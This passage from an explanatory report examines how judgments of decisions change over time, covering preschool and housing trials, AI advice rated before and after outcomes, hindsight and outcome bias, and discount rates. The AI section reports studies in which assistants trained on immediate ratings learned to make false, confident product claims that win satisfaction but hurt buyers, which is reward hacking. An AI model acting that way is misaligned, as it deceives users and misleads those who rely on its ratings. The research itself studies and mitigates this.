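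Nobody has a good explanation for the reversal. Pre-kindergarten mostly taught skills with a natural limit, such as recognising the 26 letters, which other children soon learned at school. That explains why the pre-kindergarten children lost their lead, but not why they fell behind. Durkin and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that adults in a class of 20 four-year-olds have to control behaviour so closely that children get less practice at controlling it themselves.

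### Lost gains and late returns

The children in the Tennessee study could still catch up or move ahead as adults, as the Perry children did. A trial of Head Start found early gains in language and literacy that disappeared by the end of kindergarten. Yet in 2009 the economist David Deming compared siblings born between 1976 and 1986 and found that those who had attended Head Start did better as young adults, even though their advantage in test scores had shrunk.

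When other researchers followed Deming's families for longer, the adult benefits became smaller. Among children who attended Head Start more recently, the effects were mostly negative, and those who attended were less likely to be working or studying than their siblings who had not. Because these results come from comparing siblings, they may partly reflect parents' reasons for sending one child and not another.

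Bad behaviour in the early school years can also be a misleading guide to how children turn out. Children in the Abecedarian Project, an intensive childcare trial in North Carolina, were more aggressive than the control group when they started school, but by age 30 they had been in jail or prison less often. The higher rate of offences in Tennessee is worrying, but it doesn't prove that more of these children will become criminals.

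Evidence from other state and city preschools is mixed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Pre-K Can Be Bad for Some Kids* contrasts Tennessee with a study of Boston's preschool lotteries, which found no improvement in test scores but an increase in high school graduation and college attendance. *Do State-Funded Pre-K Programs Improve Long-Run Outcomes?* (2026) examines Texas, which introduced pre-kindergarten in different districts at different times. Access raised earnings at age 27 and high school graduation by about 4% in districts that served both three- and four-year-olds, but the benefits did not appear in other districts. This suggests that a programme's length or design may determine whether any benefit returns, although the study was not a randomised trial.

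### The verdicts at year five

Suppose an official had to grade each programme five years after it started, using only what researchers had measured by then or soon afterwards.

| Programme | Evidence at about year 5 | Likely grade | Latest results | Does the grade hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Early IQ gain fading | Failure | More graduates, higher earnings, fewer violent crimes | No |
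| Moving to Opportunity | Families happier and safer, but adults no richer | Good for well-being, no economic benefit | Higher earnings for children who moved young | For adults only |
| Cambridge-Somerville | Counselling just ending; no difference in crime in 1948 | Harmless but ineffective | More crime, illness and early death by middle age | No |
| Tennessee | Early lead gone; behind in maths and science | Failure | Further behind by sixth grade | Yes, so far |

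The official would have given Perry a failing grade partly because of what the project set out to measure. A broader test at age eight might have picked up better motivation or behaviour, but it could not have measured the children's adult earnings or convictions. For Cambridge-Somerville, asking the boys would have made the grade less accurate, because many of them later remembered the programme fondly even though it had harmed them as a group.

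Four famous trials cannot show how often a judgment made after five years turns out to be wrong, because some of them became famous partly for their surprising reversals. The five-year judgment of Tennessee's programme has held up best, but researchers have followed that programme for the shortest time.

Tennessee's legislators acted on roughly five years of results. In 2016, the year after the 2015 results, they passed a law that made districts compete for pre-kindergarten money on quality, according to Vanderbilt University's *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions about how to ensure student educational* (2022). Given the sixth-grade scores, they were right not to wait. It is unknown whether the new law helped, since every child in the trial had attended before it passed. NIEER (2026), Barnett's institute, reports that the programme now meets nine of the institute's ten quality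 benchmarks and calls for a new evaluation. The high score is little reassurance, because the programme also met nine of the ten benchmarks in use when it began.

The original children have since passed through high school. The Vanderbilt team collected their graduation records and college entrance scores, but the project, which ended in June 2025, focused on the disruption caused by COVID-19. The official summary, the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021), does not compare graduation rates between the two lottery groups. The older children are now about 21, so researchers will have to wait until around 2030 to compare their earnings at the age when Moving to Opportunity's benefits became visible.

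## AI advice rated before and after its outcome

People who take advice from an AI system often find out within minutes or days whether it was any good. Researchers can therefore compare early and late ratings of the same advice without waiting years for the outcome. When the advice is rated matters to developers who use RLHF, because raters' mistakes can affect the model's later answers.

### A shop with hidden features

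Liang and colleagues built a simulated online shop to test whether later ratings produce better advice. In each scenario, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wants to pay as little as possible. The shop offers three models. A chatbot assistant has a table of their prices and features, though the table has no information on some features. The customer can't see the features, and sometimes can't see the prices either, so they have to ask the assistant. The customer then buys one of the three models or buys nothing.

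In this shop, hindsight feedback means that the customer learns whether the product has the required feature before rating the service.

Liang and colleagues also scored each purchase by a fixed rule, which they call true utility:

- no purchase scores 0;
- a product without the required feature scores −1;
- a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

In one scenario, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not specified. If B lacks 8K, a customer scores 1 for buying C, 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77 for buying A, and −1 for buying B. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

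Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model made by Meta, played the customers in the training, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. The assistants, which were smaller Meta models, were trained on 10,000 of these comparisons. To check the model's judgments, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model's preference every time. That supports using a model as the judge in this simple shop, but ten scenarios are too few to show how often its judgments would differ from people's.

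### Why early ratings reward optimism

A customer who rates AI advice before seeing the outcome has to rely on a forecast. To simplify, the rating reflects the purchase's expected value, given the probabilities the customer believes after the conversation.

The assistant can change those probabilities by what it says. Suppose that televisions like B have 8K resolution half the time. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the customer's expected utility from buying B is

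0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

If it states confidently that B has 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure, the sum is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

The television is the same in both cases, but the second customer leaves happier and gives a better rating. Training then makes confident claims of this kind more common, whether or not they are true. Liang and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

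Hindsight simulation replaces the customer's probabilities with those of a separate simulator, which determines whether B has 8K without access to the conversation. A false claim may still persuade the customer to buy B, but half of the buyers now discover that it lacks the feature before they give a rating. The assistant can no longer earn a higher reward by raising expectations the product won't meet.

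The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it gives B the feature 60% of the time instead of 50%, B's ratings will be somewhat too high, but the assistant can't increase that error by what it says. Liang and colleagues tested this by using the assistant's own, weaker model as the simulator. Average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

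Hindsight ratings can still be unfair in single cases. If an assistant honestly tells a customer that B is a gamble, and the customer buys it and loses, the customer may blame the assistant, which would be outcome bias. Such bad luck should mostly average out over thousands of comparisons.

The theory also covers effects that arrive over a longer period. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps into the future, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

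γ^(N+1) × (best possible benefit per step − worst possible) ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and a range of benefits of 1, the limit on the error falls from 9 when raters see no further steps to about 0.05 when they see 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. A longer horizon therefore guarantees accurate ratings only if later effects lose weight fairly quickly. The proof also takes the person's preferences as fixed.

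### Higher ratings, worse purchases

In the simulated shop, customers using a Llama-2-7B assistant trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 but raised average utility to 0.18.

Longer training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility. The figures above come from a method that keeps generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model. A method that learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons did less damage, with an average utility of −0.51. Liang and colleagues found the same conflict between satisfaction and utility when the assistant recommended restaurants or online courses.

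*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same group, measured how training on immediate ratings changed what assistants claimed about products. It controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product in each scenario. When the table did not specify whether that product had the desired feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the table stated that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

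The researchers also estimated the probability the model gave to each claim being true, using the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. After training, the assistant's claims matched those probabilities much less closely, so it had not simply become worse at reading the table. The explanation based on expectations would predict this, since a false claim earns the same immediate rating as a true one if the customer believes it.

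### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants on 200 people recruited online, 100 for each training method. Each participant received one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement, and could ask about the feature or the price before deciding. They rated the service as soon as they decided. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

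| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The assistants received similar immediate ratings, but their second ratings, given minutes later, differed by more than a point. Chance variation between participants is very unlikely to explain a difference this large (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸).

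Higher immediate ratings went with higher utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but there was no significant relationship among users of the other assistant. This suggests that first impressions can be a fair guide to advice, unless developers have trained the system to produce good ones.

The study's 200 participants saw only replies that the researchers had generated beforehand for ten scenarios, so the tiny p-value is mostly evidence of how people react to those conversations. The simulated tests are better evidence of how the assistants would do with other products. Nobody spent their own money, and half the participants finished within five minutes. The second rating measures satisfaction just after participants learned one fact, although Liang and colleagues call it a measure of long-term satisfaction.

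### The cheaper dishwasher

Learning how a purchase turned out does not show how the alternatives would have turned out. In one simulated scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A, at $950, and model B, at $770, both had them. The hindsight-trained assistant said that A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it.

The utility of that purchase is 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81, which is quite good. But the customer paid $180 too much and could not tell, because the feedback covered only the dishwasher they bought. The men who remembered the Cambridge-Somerville programme fondly were in a similar position.

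Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of "partial hindsight", which they used for most of their training and which may still reward an assistant for hiding prices. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, in which the rater receives full information about the outcome. That is easy to provide in a simulated shop with three products, but a real customer seldom has it. The study with people had a related gap. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they could not mark down an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase.

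### Forty-four hours later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who used chatbots in their own lives and installed a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. When a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini concerned one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asked the participant to rate the answer. It then checked for an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. When one arrived, such as a booking confirmation after a request for travel advice, BITE showed the participant the original conversation and asked for a new rating.

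The extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Many ratings changed:

| Quality rated | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most changes were unfavourable to the chatbot (a higher harmfulness rating is worse), but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. In interviews, participants gave sensible reasons for changing their minds. One had relied on ChatGPT to email colleagues confidently about a workplace policy, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. Others tried the advice or compared it with other sources. Some ratings improved. For example, a teaching assistant rated an answer as more relevant and accurate after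 consulting several research papers.

These results are only exploratory, and the clarity ratings show how little data there is. All 29 changes in clarity were decreases. If they were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be less than one in a hundred million, but the reported p-value is 0.068. The researchers presumably compared averages for each participant, which is sensible because one person's ratings tend to be similar, but it leaves a sample of at most eight. They also tested five qualities. If those tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result by chance would be about 23%.

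It is also unclear what the participants had learned by the second rating. An email that resembles a conversation doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice, or that the advice caused what the email describes. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, so the study contains little evidence about purchases or careers. Repeated surveys can also make people more critical, and one participant said the surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that without objective measures of success they can't distinguish better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias. The shopping study is stronger on this point because its utility score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the assistant.

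### More than two dates

Both studies compare an early judgment with a later one, by which time a fairly simple fact has often become known, such as whether the television has 8K resolution or whether the workplace policy is in force. In the shop, the researchers also fixed the standard by telling each participant what to look for, so only the evidence could change between the two ratings.

A third, later rating could reverse the second. The customer might find hardly anything to watch in 8K, or the television might break after two years. The second rating would then be misleading, much as a five-year grade was for Perry Preschool. Developers could wait for real events instead of simulating them, but they would still have to decide when to stop waiting, and by then the customer might want different things from a television.

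Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, waited longer and included a control group. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The advice had lowered their well-being at first, but by the follow-up their well-being was no better or worse than the control group's.

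The early measurement was therefore too negative in this trial but too positive in the shop, so developers can't correct for timing simply by marking down every immediate rating. However, the trial measured well-being, and people can have good reason to value advice that doesn't change their mood.

Repeated measurements give a fuller picture than two. In a randomised experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI systems that sought a relationship with the user with systems that avoided one. People's mood in the moment was about 2.5 percentage points higher with the relationship-seeking systems. But a study that ended after the first session would have missed that this effect declined by 0.12 points with each session and that these systems did not improve people's psychosocial health.

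## Why the verdicts changed

Whether a changed verdict corrects a mistake depends on why it changed. A shopper who lowers a chatbot's rating after learning that a television lacks 8K resolution is correcting a factual mistake, since the television already lacked it at the first rating. Someone who praised the one-child policy in 1983 and condemned it after the Cairo conference may have learned no new facts.

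### Six sources of change

A verdict can change because new effects occur or because better evidence arrives about old ones. The wells in Tamil Nadu had not yet run dry when Borlaug received his Nobel Prize, so the judges could at most have predicted the loss. If the Californian studies are right, DDT had already raised some women's risk of breast cancer decades before anyone tested the stored blood.

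People also revise their estimates of what would have happened without the decision, as demographers did when they rejected the official account of how many children Chinese women would otherwise have had. They adopt new standards, such as reproductive rights. They describe the decision differently, for example by calling an order about American farms a worldwide ban. Knowing the result can also bias people's judgment, even when the result is irrelevant to the question.

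The drained marsh example could not illustrate all six reasons, because there was no doubt about what would have happened otherwise and nobody disputed what the council had decided. In the real cases, several reasons usually contributed to the change.

| Case | New effects | Better evidence about old effects | New counterfactual | New standard | New description | Bias from knowing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
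| DDT and the ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Possible |
| Green Revolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Possible |
| One-child policy | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Social experiments | Yes | Partly | No | Doubtful | No | Unlikely |
| AI advice | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Possible |

The entries for standards are the most debatable. Perry Preschool failed by its founder's test, which was IQ, and did well once researchers counted jobs and arrests. The measure changed much more than the values did. People in the 1960s already wanted poor children to finish school and stay out of prison, and they cared about IQ largely because they expected higher IQs to help with that.

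It is hard to tell whether the verdict on DDT changed because people cared more about birds or because they knew more about them. Experts had warned of the danger to wildlife in the 1940s with little effect, which suggests that values later shifted. But people also learned something new, that DDT thinned eggshells. The Green Revolution presents a similar difficulty. Its donors already cared about the poor, while environmental objections did not become mainstream until about 1992.

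"Green Revolution" can mean the new seeds alone or the seeds together with wells, fertiliser and government prices. Admirers tend to credit the seeds, while critics tend to blame the whole package, so they are partly judging different decisions. Chinese officials changed how they described their policy when they started counting the 400 million prevented births from 1980 instead of 1970.

In the two rows marked "partly" for evidence, most of the change came from events that had not yet happened at the time of the earlier verdicts. Improved evidence had a smaller effect. Some of China's missing girls turned out to be alive but unregistered, and better statistical tests made Perry's results more credible.

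AI advice gets a "partly" for new effects because people's well-being changed between measurements in the British trial of GPT-4o, whereas in the simulated shop the television's resolution was fixed before the first rating. It gets a "no" for the counterfactual because the customer who overpaid for a dishwasher never learned that a cheaper one would have been good enough, and so had no reason to change their judgment. The social experiments also get a "no" for the counterfactual, because the control group stayed the same throughout.

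Nobody has measured how much hindsight bias affected the historical verdicts, so this report calls it only "possible". The best check is a document written before the result. Bongaarts and Greenhalgh's 1985 article shows that people could foresee China's ageing, so saying this today is not hindsight bias. But Chinese officials expected births to surge once they lifted the limit, so anyone who now finds it obvious that births would stay low may be overestimating how clear this was at the time, although Basten and Jiang did doubt the surge in 2015. The bias is least likely in the randomised trials, because comparing two groups does not require judging what past officials could have known.

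### The war in Nepal

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), tested it on students in Israel. They read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. For four of the five groups, the passage ended with a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the endings were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

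Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students told of a British victory rated this 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1.

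Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff told new participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, the gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not seen an ending, the gap was 8.7 points.

He and Ruth Beyth also studied real predictions. Just before Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events that had not.

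Later studies suggest that hindsight bias is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An older review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations.

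Direct repeats of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found the bias (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, gives the effect as 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failed replications. In one, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The bias is probably real, since so many other studies support it, but its size seems to vary a good deal with the people and the material.

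A shift of about ten points could change a close judgment, but it is too small to explain how DDT went from a Nobel Prize to a ban. The laboratory figures may be too low for famous events, however. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review, reports that the bias grows when people have a good causal story for what happened. Fischhoff's students had only a paragraph to read, whereas writers have had decades to refine the stories of DDT and the Green Revolution.

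### The same operation, two ratings

Outcome bias can occur even when the judge knows the exact odds. To isolate it, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities the decision-maker had faced (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but those seven had shown the bias too.

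In another of their experiments, the better choice led to the worse outcome. Each participant imagined a fellow student drawing cards for both of them, with each of them winning $20 whenever the student drew a red card. The student drew first from a mystery deck, whose mix of red and black was unknown, and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few reds, than after a red one. The student who lost both draws had therefore chosen better than the student who won both. Yet when the student won both, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. When the student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

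These samples were small, but the main result held up when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that saw no ending, so it can't show whether success raises the ratings or death lowers them.

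Outcome bias also seems to affect professionals. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) found that professional basketball coaches changed their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that it carried almost no information about the team.

Only 44 of the people in the replication thought they should ignore the outcome, and even those 44 rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought the outcome should count, and in many real situations they would have been right.

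### When the outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey themselves defend judging by results when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Someone who hears only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision. The result is a clue to information the judge lacks, and it is especially useful when officials have a motive to hide what they knew. Historians of secretive governments are often in this position. The result stops being a useful clue when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew, as participants did in the heart case.

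Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, extends the defence to judges who do have the file, because they may have misread it. The drained marsh can show how this works. Suppose that a judge rereads the engineers' papers and can't decide whether they supported a flood risk of 10% or of 50%. Giving the two readings equal weight, the judge puts the risk at 30%. Then the judge learns that the sea broke through. A flood is five times as likely if 50% was the right reading, so the probability of that reading rises to

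0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5/6,

and the judge's estimate of the original risk rises to

5/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% = 43%.

That is an increase of 13 points, more than the average in Fischhoff's experiment, and the judge has done nothing irrational. So higher estimates from people who know the outcome don't by themselves prove a bias. Fischhoff had allowed that his participants might be learning something from the outcome, though he doubted it.

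The people who tried to recall their predictions about Nixon are harder to defend. A LessWrong post, *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, argues that learning of an event should raise your estimate of the probability you once gave it. This is sound for decent forecasters who have forgotten their exact numbers, since they will usually have given higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't. But if people knew how good their forecasts were and made this inference correctly, the probabilities they recalled for events that occurred would be right on average. Fischhoff and Beyth's participants recalled probabilities that were too high, which gave them credit for foresight they had not had.

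Roese and Vohs suggest using hindsight freely for current actions and future plans, but not to judge people who didn't have it. If a later X-ray reveals a tumour, the present doctor should treat it, but that does not mean an earlier doctor should have seen it on an X-ray that looked clear. A council that has found layers of sand under one marsh should think carefully before draining the next, whether or not the first engineers were to blame.

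Following this rule takes more than good intentions. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. For a fair judgment of Ruckelshaus, reading the 1972 hearing record would help more than resolving to be fair.

### What people could count early

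The early verdicts in all five cases rested heavily on what people could measure early. Health workers could count malaria cases within a season or two of spraying. Harvests and births appear in annual statistics, children can take an IQ test at the end of preschool, and a shopper can rate a chatbot immediately. Cancer, empty wells, and changes in adult earnings and the ratio of workers to pensioners took much longer to appear.

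As with the ratings of AI advice, early measurements could be too favorable or too unfavorable. They made DDT look better than it was and Perry Preschool look like a failure.

The one-child policy is a partial exception, because much of the moral verdict on it changed as a result of new values rather than new facts. The evidence available in 1983 was already enough to condemn it by the standard of reproductive rights. Perry's reputation improved because of new facts, and even someone with the values of the 1960s would think better of the preschool after seeing its pupils' later earnings and arrests.

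### Which reversals reveal a mistake

Better evidence about old effects can show that an earlier judgment was mistaken, but a reversal alone does not. The shopper who was pleased with a television that lacked 8K was wrong at the time, and so was anyone who thought in 1960 that DDT posed no risk to birds of prey.

A new counterfactual reveals a mistake if it is a better answer to the same question. The record of similar countries revealed a mistake of this kind in the official estimate of China's prevented births. How the one-child policy compares with the milder campaign of the 1970s is a different question from how it compares with no limits at all, so both answers can be right.

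A new description of a decision can introduce a mistake as easily as remove one. People who read Ruckelshaus's order in 1972 understood it correctly, but critics later mistakenly called it a worldwide ban.

New effects show that an earlier judge was wrong only if the judge had predicted something else. Anyone who reported in 1964 that malaria had almost gone from Sri Lanka was correct, but it was a mistake to assume that the disease would not return.

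If only the standard has changed, the earlier judge may have had every fact right. Critics can still argue that the judge valued the wrong things, but they need a better reason than that the new standard is more recent. Hindsight and outcome bias are reasons to distrust the later verdict only as a judgment of the people who decided. A biased critic of the marsh council may blame its engineers unfairly and still be right about how much damage the flood did.

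A mistaken verdict may still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. In 1980, for example, someone who doubted that the new seeds were saving many infants was probably wrong, but had no good estimate to rely on.

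## Whether counting effects for longer settles the verdict

Many verdicts in the earlier cases changed because important effects arrived after people had made up their minds. Counting every effect of a decision, however late, would have included the diabetes that followed the Green Revolution and the higher adult earnings of children from the preschool and housing trials. But it would not necessarily settle the verdict, because people who know every effect can still disagree about the total, and in practice nobody knows more than a small part of it.

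### An eighty-year policy

Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a policy brings a benefit of 10 a year for twenty years, then a loss of 6 a year for sixty years, and no effect after that. The running total is +200 at year 20, falls to zero around year 53 and ends at −160 in year 80. If every year counts equally, the policy was a mistake, and anyone who called it a success in year 20 judged it too early.

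Economists and governments, however, usually count later effects for less. With a yearly discount rate r, the total becomes

value = sum over all years of (effect in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t).

At 3%, an effect in year 50 counts for 23% of the same effect today. At 1% it counts for 61%. The policy's totals are:

| Discount rate | Twenty years of benefits | Sixty years of losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
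| 0% | 200 | −360 | −160 |
| 1% | 180 | −221 | −41 |
| 3% | 149 | −92 | +57 |

The sign of the net effect depends on the discount rate because the losses come later than the benefits, and discounting shrinks later effects more. A rate of 3% removes about a quarter of the benefits but three-quarters of the losses. Before discounting, the losses are 1.8 times as large as the benefits, but at any rate above about 1.6% the benefits are larger.

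At a 3% discount rate, extending the horizon would not change the verdict. Even if the losses continued forever instead of stopping in year 80, they would come to only 111 after discounting, against benefits of 149. Two people who count every effect and agree on the size of each can therefore still reach opposite conclusions if they use different discount rates.

Disagreements like this affect real policy. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much to spend on limiting climate change, and Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* traces their dispute almost entirely to their discount rates, which were 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus. For the eighty-year policy, Stern's rate gives −10 and Nordhaus's gives +82.

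### Reasons to discount, good and bad

Economists often build a discount rate from the Ramsey equation, named after the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g.

Here g is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which well-being itself is discounted merely because it comes later. In percentages, Stern's discount rate was 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 and Nordhaus's was 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

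Someone can treat all times alike and still discount money heavily. A French government report of 2005 set δ at zero and still arrived at a discount rate of 4%, on the assumption that people would become much richer. If the policy's gains and losses are in pounds, a judge might approve of it because the people who lose 6 a year will be richer than those who gained 10. If they turn out to be poorer, the argument fails and their losses should count for more. If the figures already measure well-being, growth is irrelevant and only δ matters.

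The philosopher Henry Sidgwick and Ramsey held that δ should be zero. The basic argument is impartiality. A headache hurts just as much in one year as in another, so curing it is worth the same in both.

Tyler Cowen added an argument that Greaves illustrates with a woman called Sarah, who could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly happier in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems obviously better. But a pure time preference of even 1% a year cuts the value of her life by more than 60% if it is moved a century later, so that outcome counts as much worse although it is worse for nobody.

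People who prefer earlier well-being can also judge a choice differently on the decision date and the judgment date. Greaves imagines Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but gives a doughnut 60% less weight for each day he has to wait for it. On Monday he would rather have one doughnut on Tuesday, worth 0.4 to him, than two on Wednesday, worth 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. By Wednesday neither day is in the future, so he counts them equally and regrets his choice, as he could have predicted on Monday.

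The eighty-year policy can produce the same regret. A planner who discounts future well-being at 3% approves the policy in year 0, with a total of +57. A successor in year 80 who counts all past years equally gets −160 and condemns it, although both have the same information. They could avoid the conflict by applying the 3% rate to the past as well, but then one death a century ago would count as much as 19 deaths today.

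Defenders of pure time preference reply that people may favour those close to them. Parents can put their own children before strangers, so perhaps a generation can put itself before its descendants. Kenneth Arrow calculated that complete impartiality could require people to save more than two-thirds of their income, even though their descendants would probably be richer. Other economists answer that this figure depends on his assumptions. If extra consumption loses value more quickly, or technology makes future people richer anyway, impartiality requires much less saving.

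Cowen and Derek Parfit replied more directly that future well-being can matter as much as present well-being without anyone being obliged to maximise the total. This seems right, and it is relevant here because nobody judging an old policy is being asked to save anything. Arrow's argument might excuse the planners for favouring their own generation, but it doesn't make the later losses any smaller.

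A similar distinction applies to the argument from democracy, that governments should discount the future because voters do. Voters' preferences may affect what a government is entitled to do, but their impatience in year 0 is no evidence about how much anyone will suffer in year 60.

The case based on investment is stronger. If people can earn 3% on their savings, they could save the policy's early benefits, pay for all sixty years of losses and have 605 left in year 80. A project that returns less than other available investments is therefore a poor use of money. But this helps the people who bear the losses only if somebody saves the benefits for them, which a judge in year 80 can check.

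It might seem sensible to average over several rates when nobody knows which is right, but the average depends on the date at which one values the policy. Suppose a planner gives 1% a probability of two-thirds and 3% a probability of one-third. Averaging the totals as valued in year 0, as Martin Weitzman proposed, gives

2/3 × (−41) + 1/3 × 57 = −8.

Christian Gollier pointed out that one could instead average the values at the end. By year 80, interest has turned −41 into −90 and +57 into +605, so the average is

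2/3 × (−90) + 1/3 × 605 = +142.

The planner rejects the policy on the first calculation and approves it on the second. Greaves considers neither method fundamental. She would compare expected well-being under each choice, which depends on people's wealth when the gains and losses arrived.

A single discount rate hides too many of these considerations. Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that over such long periods the rate is at best a poor proxy for the reasons behind it. It would be clearer to state who gains, who loses and how well off each group is likely to be. Among the reasons for discounting, pure time preference is the hardest to justify in a verdict on what happened.

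### Totals that never settle

The eighty-year policy had a final total. Suppose instead that a decision's effects are +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on, doubling and changing sign each year. The running total is then 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, −21, and it keeps changing sign every year, however long we count. Discounting settles the sign only if the rate is above 100% a year, because the weights must more than halve each year to outweigh the doubling of the effects.

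No real policy has effects that double forever, but the total can keep changing sign even if the effects stop growing. Effects of +1, −2, +2, −2, +2 give totals of 1, −1, 1, −1, 1.

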